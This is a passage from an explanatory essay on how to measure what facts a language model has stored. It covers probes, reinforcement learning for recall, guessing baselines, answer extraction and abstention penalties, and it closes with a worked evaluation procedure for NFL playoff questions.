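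Such cases limit what a user can gain from drawing more samples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over the three models, for different ways of choosing an answer:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0 |
| Sample with the highest probability | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0 |
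| Any right answer among the samples | 44.3 |

When the probe had to choose from answers the model had produced, it scored 23.7%, only 2.5 points above greedy decoding. A user couldn't reach the 32.0%, because they would already need to know the right answer to add it to the list. The last row, which is pass@k with k at 1,000, is nearly twice the probe's score. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the extra right answers were guesses, which would explain why the probe couldn't pick them out.

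### What a probe may be detecting

A probe learns whatever separates the right answers from the wrong ones in its training examples, and that may not be truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023) trained probes on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters, using true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of unfamiliar scientific statements. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Training on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

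They also trained probes without labels, by looking for a property that reverses when a statement is negated. These probes were right 50% to 57% of the time and had mostly learned to detect the negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more varied examples wouldn't fully solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, and these statements tend to have other things in common. A probe might still do very well on the test by detecting whether a statement is both true and commonly believed, or whether it appears in textbooks.

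Later results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variants and on question answering, but adds that the probes probably capture a mixture of truth and accepted belief. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes didn't transfer reliably between tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a way to reconcile such findings, which is that models contain some general signals of truth and others that apply only in one domain.

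*Inside-Out* avoids part of this problem, because its probe faces the same four relations in training and testing, and no negations. Gekhman and colleagues also took several steps to stop the probe from learning something easier than correctness:

- The wrong answers in its training set came from the model itself. If the researchers had made them up, the probe could have learned to detect answers that the model found unlikely.
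- Each training question had one right and one wrong answer, and the model's greedy answer was right. Otherwise the right answers would have come mostly from questions the model could answer, and the probe might have learned to spot easy questions.
- K compares answers only within a question, so spotting easy questions wouldn't improve it.
- They removed training questions that also appeared in the test, along with some other overlaps.

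The probe could still be detecting common belief rather than truth. That matters little for questions about record labels, where popular false beliefs are rare, but it would matter a great deal for questions about goldfish memory, where a false belief is common.

Answers can also differ in ways unrelated to what the model has stored. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe picked a right answer from four samples on 34 of 39 questions. A selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line succeeded on 35. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) similarly found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that when models wrote out logical conclusions, ten visible features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did, largely because the wrong answers were often fragments.

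The short names in *Inside-Out* contain fewer clues of this kind, but there may be some. The right answers in the probe's training set all matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which tends to produce odd text. A probe that had partly learned to recognise cleanly written names would favour a reference answer that the researchers added by hand. Training a classifier on only the text of the questions and answers would help to rule this out. Villuri and colleagues list such controls among the steps that earlier work left undone.

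Finally, *Inside-Out* has the same limit as Laubrock's experiment with classifiers, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts draw on the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them or act on them.

### A ranking hidden behind "Yes"

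An evaluator may not need a probe for yes/no questions. Villuri and colleagues gave 1,200 sets of premises, each with a proposed conclusion, to a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

The model's probabilities were much more informative than its answers. For a randomly chosen pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, its preference for "YES" over "NO" was stronger for the valid one 89% of the time, compared with 96% for a probe. The model answered "YES" to everything because it always gave "YES" a higher probability than "NO", even when the difference was small. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "YES" raised accuracy to 81%, as did including four worked examples in the prompt. Correcting the probabilities with a content-free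 input, as in the "N/A" method, gave an accuracy of only 56%.

If a model answers "Yes" for all 32 NFL teams, an evaluator could likewise sort the teams by the probability of "Yes" and mark the top 14 as playoff teams. Whether this works depends on how much the model has stored about each team.

The probe's advantage over the output probabilities fell from 7.6 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.8 at 8 billion. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. But their main test gave the models the premises, while *Inside-Out* tested recall. A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out* either, because K depends only on the order of the answers, which stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount.

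### Rewarding right answers

If a right answer has a low probability, further training might make it more likely. Yang, Zang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026). They told models to answer factual questions with a single name or phrase and no reasoning. For each training question, the model wrote five answers, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave each a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

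The researchers removed every test question that asked about the same fact as a training question. To find these, they first searched for similar questions and then had a model compare the pairs. This reduced the Natural Questions test from 3,610 questions to 3,300. The table gives accuracy in percent with greedy decoding, before and after training:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
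|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.15 → 46.39 | 22.79 → 36.91 | 21.42 → 34.12 |
| TriviaQA | 63.54 → 69.89 | 54.86 → 65.85 | 49.39 → 59.94 |
| PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 23.52 → 31.44 | 21.07 → 27.48 | 16.96 → 22.27 |
| SimpleQA | 5.43 → 4.74 | 3.56 → 4.33 | 4.15 → 3.88 |

The paper's tables label the starting models "Base", but all three are instruction-tuned, so they had already been through post-training. The results therefore show what more post-training can do for an assistant and may not apply to a model that only continues text.

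Ordinary training on the correct answers helped much less than reinforcement learning, and left Llama at 29.45% on Natural Questions, slightly below where it started. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over between tests, except to and from SimpleQA, so the models didn't just learn patterns specific to one set of questions. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters gained about as much on Natural Questions as the smaller models did.

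Some of the measured gain may come from answers becoming easier to grade after training. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The grading model accepted 45 of the first hundred and 59 of the second, a rise of 14, while the people accepted 56 and 64, a rise of 8. The grading model had rejected 11 correct answers from before training and 5 from after. These samples are too small to give a reliable correction, but they suggest the true improvement in recall could be smaller than the table shows.

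### How far down the right answer was

To find out which wrong answers the training had fixed, Yang and colleagues drew 128 samples per question from each model before training and counted how many were right. They call this count the answer's accessibility. They then looked at the test questions that the model had got wrong with greedy decoding:

| Right answers in 128 samples, before training | Share answered correctly after training |
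|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

(Greedy decoding can miss an answer that makes up more than half of the samples if the model words it in several ways, because each wording may be less likely than a single wrong answer.)

A model may have learned a fact even if the correct answer appears in none of its samples. An answer with a probability of 0.5% has a 53% chance of being absent from 128 samples. The cases that training fixed may involve such facts, though a few could be lucky guesses.

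Yang and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after training, for up to 256 samples. On Natural Questions, the trained models did as well with one or two samples as the original models did with 16 or 32. At 256 samples, most of the difference had disappeared. They infer that training raised the probability of correct answers that the original models rarely gave, and did not add new ones.

The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems. As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% on any question the model has some chance of answering correctly, so two models' scores will tend to converge whether the right answers come from memory or from guessing. Someone choosing at random among the 31 possible opponents of the Chiefs would almost certainly name the Chargers within 256 attempts. The improvement in the top answer on facts left out of training is better evidence, because random guessing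 would rarely put the right answer first.

### Why voting didn't help much

Majority voting draws several samples and returns the most common answer. Yang and colleagues found that voting over 32 samples from the original models improved accuracy only slightly, and that using 8, 16 or 64 samples instead made no meaningful difference. In *Inside-Out*, voting over 1,000 samples scored less than one point higher than greedy decoding.

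Voting picks the answer the model gives most often, which for short factual answers is usually the greedy one. If the Broncos have a probability of 0.40 and the Chargers 0.02, about 13 of 32 votes will go to the Broncos and perhaps one to the Chargers. More votes would make the Broncos' win more certain. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one but greedy decoding misses it, which can happen when the model words it in several ways. The evaluator then has to group the wordings by meaning, or the right answer's votes will be split.

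Reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities, so it can make a minority answer the most likely one. Asking the original models to reason step by step helped more than voting, but it helped less than reinforcement learning and did so less consistently.

### The hardest training questions

Yang and colleagues also sorted the training questions by accessibility and trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each group. The questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data. Training on these alone produced, on average, 83% of the gain from training on the full data.

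The other 82% of the data could produce much more than the remaining 17% of the gain. Training only on the middle group, questions with 3 to 64 right answers, produced 70% of the full gain, and training only on questions with 65 or more produced 31%. Together with the 83% from the hardest questions, these figures add up to 184%, so the three groups must produce much of the same improvement. The hardest questions and the middle group together produced the whole gain.

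The model could learn the most from questions it had never answered correctly because it got many more attempts at them during training. It wrote 40 answers to each question, five in each of eight passes through the data. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.5% has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 40 attempts, and its probability can rise during training.

The training method also gives a rare success extra weight. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, set out the formula for the method, whose full name is Group Relative Policy Optimization. Each right answer in a group receives the weight:

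√(number of wrong answers / number of right answers)

A right answer gets a weight of 2 if it is the only right one out of five, and 0.5 if four are right. The model learns nothing from a question when all five answers are right, which is common for easy questions, or when all five are wrong, because there is no difference between the answers to learn from. Getting all five wrong is probably why accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed. The models started at around 4% to 5% and had only 2,000 training questions, so they rarely received a reward.

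### Unlocking facts or adding them

The title of Yang and colleagues' paper states that reinforcement learning "unlocks" knowledge. This is a reasonable reading for the test questions, because the rewards contained no information about the facts being tested. The model must have already stored those facts or become better at guessing them.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B on facts that it got wrong and that seemed to be missing from large collections of web text, then tested it on facts that appear often in such text but that it had failed to recall in three attempts. The two sets covered different relations, so learning to guess common birthplaces, for example, would not help on the test. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 0% to 10.1%, while ordinary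 training on the same facts raised it to only 0.96%. The small gain from ordinary training also suggests that few of the gains from reinforcement learning came from facts that the model would have got right on a fourth attempt anyway.

Most of the benefit came from training the model on its own newly sampled answers. Training on right answers sampled once, at the start, gave 2.4%. Sampling again for every batch gave 9.6%, almost as much as full reinforcement learning, even though this version never penalised wrong answers. Yang and colleagues thought the penalties mattered more, because a similar method brought Llama to only 36.70% on Natural Questions, compared with 46.39%. But their version drew new samples only once per pass through the data, which may explain some of the difference.

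The model still failed to recall about nine in ten of the frequent facts in Zhang and colleagues' test. Either it hadn't stored them, despite their frequency, or this training wasn't enough to make it recall them.

Reinforcement learning can in principle add facts about the questions used in training, because the reward indicates whether an answer is right. If a model with no memory of the Chiefs' 2025 season guesses "No" and receives a reward, it becomes more likely to answer "No" next time, and has therefore learned the result from the reward.

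Wang and colleagues give a formula for how often this happens. They apply it to reasoning, but it works equally well for recall. If a model recalls the answer with probability r and otherwise picks at random from k options, the share of its right answers that come from recall is:

r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

When r is 0.2, only a third of the right answers to a yes/no question come from recall, and the rest are rewarded guesses. If the question is which of 31 teams beat the Chiefs, 89% of the right answers come from recall. To test whether training has enabled the model to recall the Chiefs' result, an evaluator would therefore have to leave that result out of the training questions and ask for an answer that is harder to guess than "Yes" or "No".

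## What a factual accuracy score measures

Suppose a model is asked whether each of the NFL's 32 teams made the 2025 playoffs. It has stored the answers for half of them, seven of the 14 that qualified and nine of the 18 that didn't. It answers "No" for the other 16 teams, and nine of those guesses are right. The model scores 25 out of 32, or 78%, even though it has stored only half of the answers.

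### Correcting for guesses

The simplest check is to compare the score with the 56.25% that a model gets by always answering "No". An evaluator can also calculate accuracy separately for the 14 playoff teams and the 18 others, then average the two.

| Results stored | Answer to the rest | Accuracy | Average over the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "No" | 56.25% | 50% |
| 16 | "No" | 78.1% | 75% |
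| 16 | Coin flip | 75% (on average) | 75% (on average) |
| 16 | "Yes" | 71.9% | 75% |

Plain accuracy depends on how the model guesses, but the averaged figure doesn't. Either one can be rescaled so that guessing scores zero and a perfect model scores one:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This gives (0.781 − 0.5625) / 0.4375 for plain accuracy and (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 for the averaged figure. Both come to 50%, the share of results the model has stored.

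This works out exactly only because the stored results cover half of each group. If the model had stored the results for all 14 playoff teams and two of the others, it would score 100% by answering "No" to the rest, both before and after rescaling. If its 16 results were all for teams that missed the playoffs, it would answer "No" every time and its rescaled score would be zero. Winning teams get more coverage, so a real model could well have stored more of their results.

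A raw score needs less correction when the answers are harder to guess. Suppose the evaluator asks for each team's final record of wins and losses, and four of the 32 teams share the most common record (an invented figure). Giving that record for every team would score 12.5%, which is the baseline. A model that has stored 16 teams' records, including two of those four, and gives the most common record for the rest gets two more right. Its score is 18 out of 32, or 56%, which is fairly close to the 50% it has stored.

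But a wrong answer about the Chiefs' final record doesn't show that a model lacks the playoff result, because it might have stored a report of their elimination without the final standings.

### Scoring well without the question

Constant answers are a weak baseline when the options themselves contain clues. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested Gopher, a DeepMind base model with 280 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice tests of common sense. They also had it choose the likeliest answer without the question. These are the accuracies in percent:

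| Test | Random guessing | Answers only | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50.0 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.1 |

On PIQA, including the question raised the score by only seven points. The answers-only score also rose with model size, from 60.2% at 44 million parameters to 73.2% at 280 billion. The full score rose by 17.9 points over the same range, so most of that gain could have come from better use of clues in the answers. Li and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the gap between the two scores. The gap may understate what a model has learned, since the model might have answered some of the easily guessed questions correctly without those clues.

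### One set of facts, three formats

In *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023) turned the same database entries into true/false, multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The entries in the table are people's dates of birth, birthplaces and places of death. The figures are each model's percentage accuracy, excluding abstentions, and the ranges cover different ways of writing the questions.

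| Model | True/false | Four options | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77 | 51–64 | 2–20 |
| Alpaca | 61–65 | 40–42 | 6–8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1 | 0–7 | 0–3 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 | near 0 |

Rescaling to account for guessing lowers ChatGPT's true/false score to about 54% and its multiple-choice scores to between 34% and 52%. Guessing explains much of the difference between those two formats, but not the far lower short-answer scores. Recognising a birthplace may be easier than producing it, especially since Luo and colleagues chose the incorrect alternatives at random. Their grading may also have contributed, because it checked whether one string contained the other and could mark a correct date wrong if its format was unexpected.

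LLaMA-7B, a base model, scored 1% on true/false questions because it mostly didn't answer in the required form. This score can't be a measure of its knowledge, since random guessing would get 50%. Alpaca, which is the same model after training on instructions, scored over 60%.

ChatGPT also abstained often, so its percentages cover only some of the questions. To allow for this, Luo and colleagues combined precision (the share of answered questions that are right) with recall (the share of all questions that are right):

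F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can still reward guessing. If the playoff model abstains on the 16 teams it has no results for, its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 67%. If it answers "No" for all 16 instead, its F1 rises to 78%. A guess improves F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, or one in three here. Guessing the most common final record, which has a one in eight chance of being right, would lower F1.

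### Reading the answer out of the reply

A model can also lose marks because the evaluator misreads its reply. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had eight post-trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU. They tried two ways of extracting the chosen letter from the text. One searched for fixed patterns such as "Answer: C", and the other used a small language model trained for the job. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

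| Extraction method | Fixed answer format | Free reply | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | 57.7 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| Trained model | 58.0 | 59.7 | 60.3 |

Reasoning appears to make no difference with the pattern search, but to help by more than two points with the trained model. The pattern search found no answer in 8.2% of the replies with reasoning, and each of these counted as wrong.

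Four people also read 1,000 of the replies. Molfese and colleagues measured how closely each extraction method agreed with these readers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the rescaled playoff score. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the pattern search scored 97.9 on replies in a fixed format but 84.3 on replies with reasoning. The better of two trained models scored 90.3 on the replies with reasoning, and the readers' agreement with one another was 97.0. Some replies had no single answer to extract, for example because the reasoning supported C and the last line gave A.

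Requiring a fixed format makes answers easier to grade, but it can also change them. In one example, a model chose the wrong description of a desert when it had to answer with only a letter, but reached the right one when it could write freely.

### Facts with more than one published answer

Grading also assumes that the answer key is complete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a test of 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree. Sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth, for example, as either 26 or 27 August 1910. A reply counts as complete if it gives every verified answer and nothing false, partial if it gives only some of them, and failed otherwise.

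Kimi-K3, the best of 32 models, gave complete replies to 52.4% of the questions and partial replies to 45.3%. Its score would have been almost 98% on an ordinary test that accepted either answer to a question. If the answer key had listed only one, some of the partial replies would have been marked wrong.

The test measures whether a model can reproduce what sources have reported, which is useful to know about disputed facts but doesn't show which report is true. Mother Teresa was born on one day, yet a model that gives both reported dates gets full marks, while one that gives only the correct date gets a partial mark.

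### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

ElephantBench counts a reply of "I don't know" as failed, and most well-known tests treat it similarly. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded each item as right or wrong and gave nothing for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help gets 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer could still score higher than "I don't know".

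They also prove that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Abstaining scores 0.
2. The list of plausible answers is finite, and at least one of them is right.
3. So at least one answer has a probability above zero of being right, from the test-taker's point of view.
4. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, which beats abstaining.

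On average, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point, and answering "No" about an unfamiliar NFL team earns 0.56. The argument also applies to a model with a search engine when the search fails.

The proof does not establish how models behave. To explain their behavior, Kalai and colleagues rely on the claim that developers choose data, methods and models by their test scores. This is plausible, but their survey shows only what the tests reward.

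Their comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the reward can matter. On SimpleQA, the percentages were:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told that abstaining earns nothing | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told that abstaining earns nothing | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

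In the first comparison, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it was wrong almost four times as often. When both models had a reason to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. Its lower score in the first comparison came from abstaining, probably not from storing fewer facts.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question and taking marks off for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty must therefore be:

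L = t / (1 − t)

At t = 0.75, this gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 preprint incorrectly gives 2, which would set the threshold at two-thirds. The 2026 version has the correct figure.

This is how the playoff model scores if it answers "No" about the 16 missing teams, and if it abstains on them:

| Threshold t | Penalty | Always answers | Abstains on 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 18 | 16 |
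| 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −38 | 16 |

With a penalty of 3, the model gains 25 points for right answers and loses 21 for its seven errors. At t = 0.5, guessing is still the better policy because "No" has a 56% chance of being right. The best policy depends on the penalty, so a model can't determine it without the scoring rule.

A fixed penalty that the model isn't told about has the opposite problem to plain accuracy, since it may punish a model for a useful guess. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has a drawback, because users rarely state a confidence threshold. The scheme also gives no credit for a hedged answer such as "I would guess…".

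Adoption seems limited so far. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score", the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating that rule in the prompts as well. ElephantBench, also from 2026, gives no credit for abstaining.

### Whether models follow the stated rule

On SimpleQA, the frontier models Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

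Smaller models may not respond to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

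Moon also looked for contradictory decisions. A model that declines a question at t = 0.5 shouldn't answer it at t = 0.9, unless the stated threshold has changed its confidence. In the worst case, a model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions. Even when the prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was right, the threshold had little effect on whether the model answered or abstained.

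A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model can tell which facts it has stored. If the model in the playoff example abstained on 16 teams at random, it would withhold about eight results it had stored and guess about eight it hadn't. With a penalty of 3, it would score about 2 points, compared with 16 for a model that abstained only on the teams whose results it hadn't stored.

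One alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had models estimate how likely their answers were to be correct, adjusted the estimates using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers whose estimates were above the threshold. The share of questions answered then fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 4% at t = 0.9, as it should. The method depended on adjusting with suitable questions. When Moon adjusted the estimates on TriviaQA and applied the same adjustment to the more obscure PopQA, the method did worse at t = 0.75 than abstaining on every question.

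Training might help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to train models on stated targets did not make them behave differently at different targets, and proposes a method to fix this. Moon's attempt had mixed results. One model trained at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. Training at four thresholds removed nearly all such reversals, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made the model answer almost everything again.

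### A procedure for the playoff question

An evaluator might want to know what a model answers by default, what better prompts can get it to answer, or how well its abstentions match the gaps in its memory. Each of these needs a different measurement, though all three can use the same questions.

1. Name the team and the season in every question, and include all 32 teams. Use several seasons, because coin flips on 16 teams can easily move a score by two teams, or 6 percentage points. Add a season that ended after the training data did, to show how far informed guessing gets the model. All three measurements need this.

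2. For the default answer, ask once in the layout that users will use, with greedy decoding. Don't correct the result for a preference for "No", since users will get the uncorrected answer.

3. To find out what the model can be brought to answer, use a few-shot prompt with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" examples. Take the examples from seasons outside the test and vary their order.

4. For the same purpose, ask whether each team made the playoffs and whether it missed them, and count a team only if both answers are right. If the playoff model says "No" to both questions about every missing team, its score falls from 25 to 16, the number of results it has stored. If it instead guesses consistently that those teams missed the playoffs, it still scores 25, because sensible guesses pass this check.

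5. Try several wordings, choose the best on some seasons and report its score on others. Then ask for the final record, which is harder to guess. Both steps help to find what the model can recall.

6. Draw perhaps 20 samples for each question. With four wordings and both directions, that makes 5,120 replies per season. Report how often the right answer comes up, not just whether it ever does. The agreement between samples also gives a measure of confidence, which helps with the question about gaps.

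7. Grade replies by meaning, and have people check a sample from each prompt format. A reply such as "They fell short" should count as "No". Grading errors affect all three measurements.

8. To test whether the model abstains in the right places, offer "I don't know" as a reply and state the penalty, using at least two thresholds. Report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and count the questions it declines at the lower threshold but answers at the higher one. Compare the scores with those for always answering and always abstaining.

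9. Next to every accuracy figure, give the score for always answering "No", the average over playoff and non-playoff teams, and the score on the season the model can't have stored. For a multiple-choice version, add the score without the question. These baselines show how much of the default score could be guesswork, and how much a better prompt has added beyond it.
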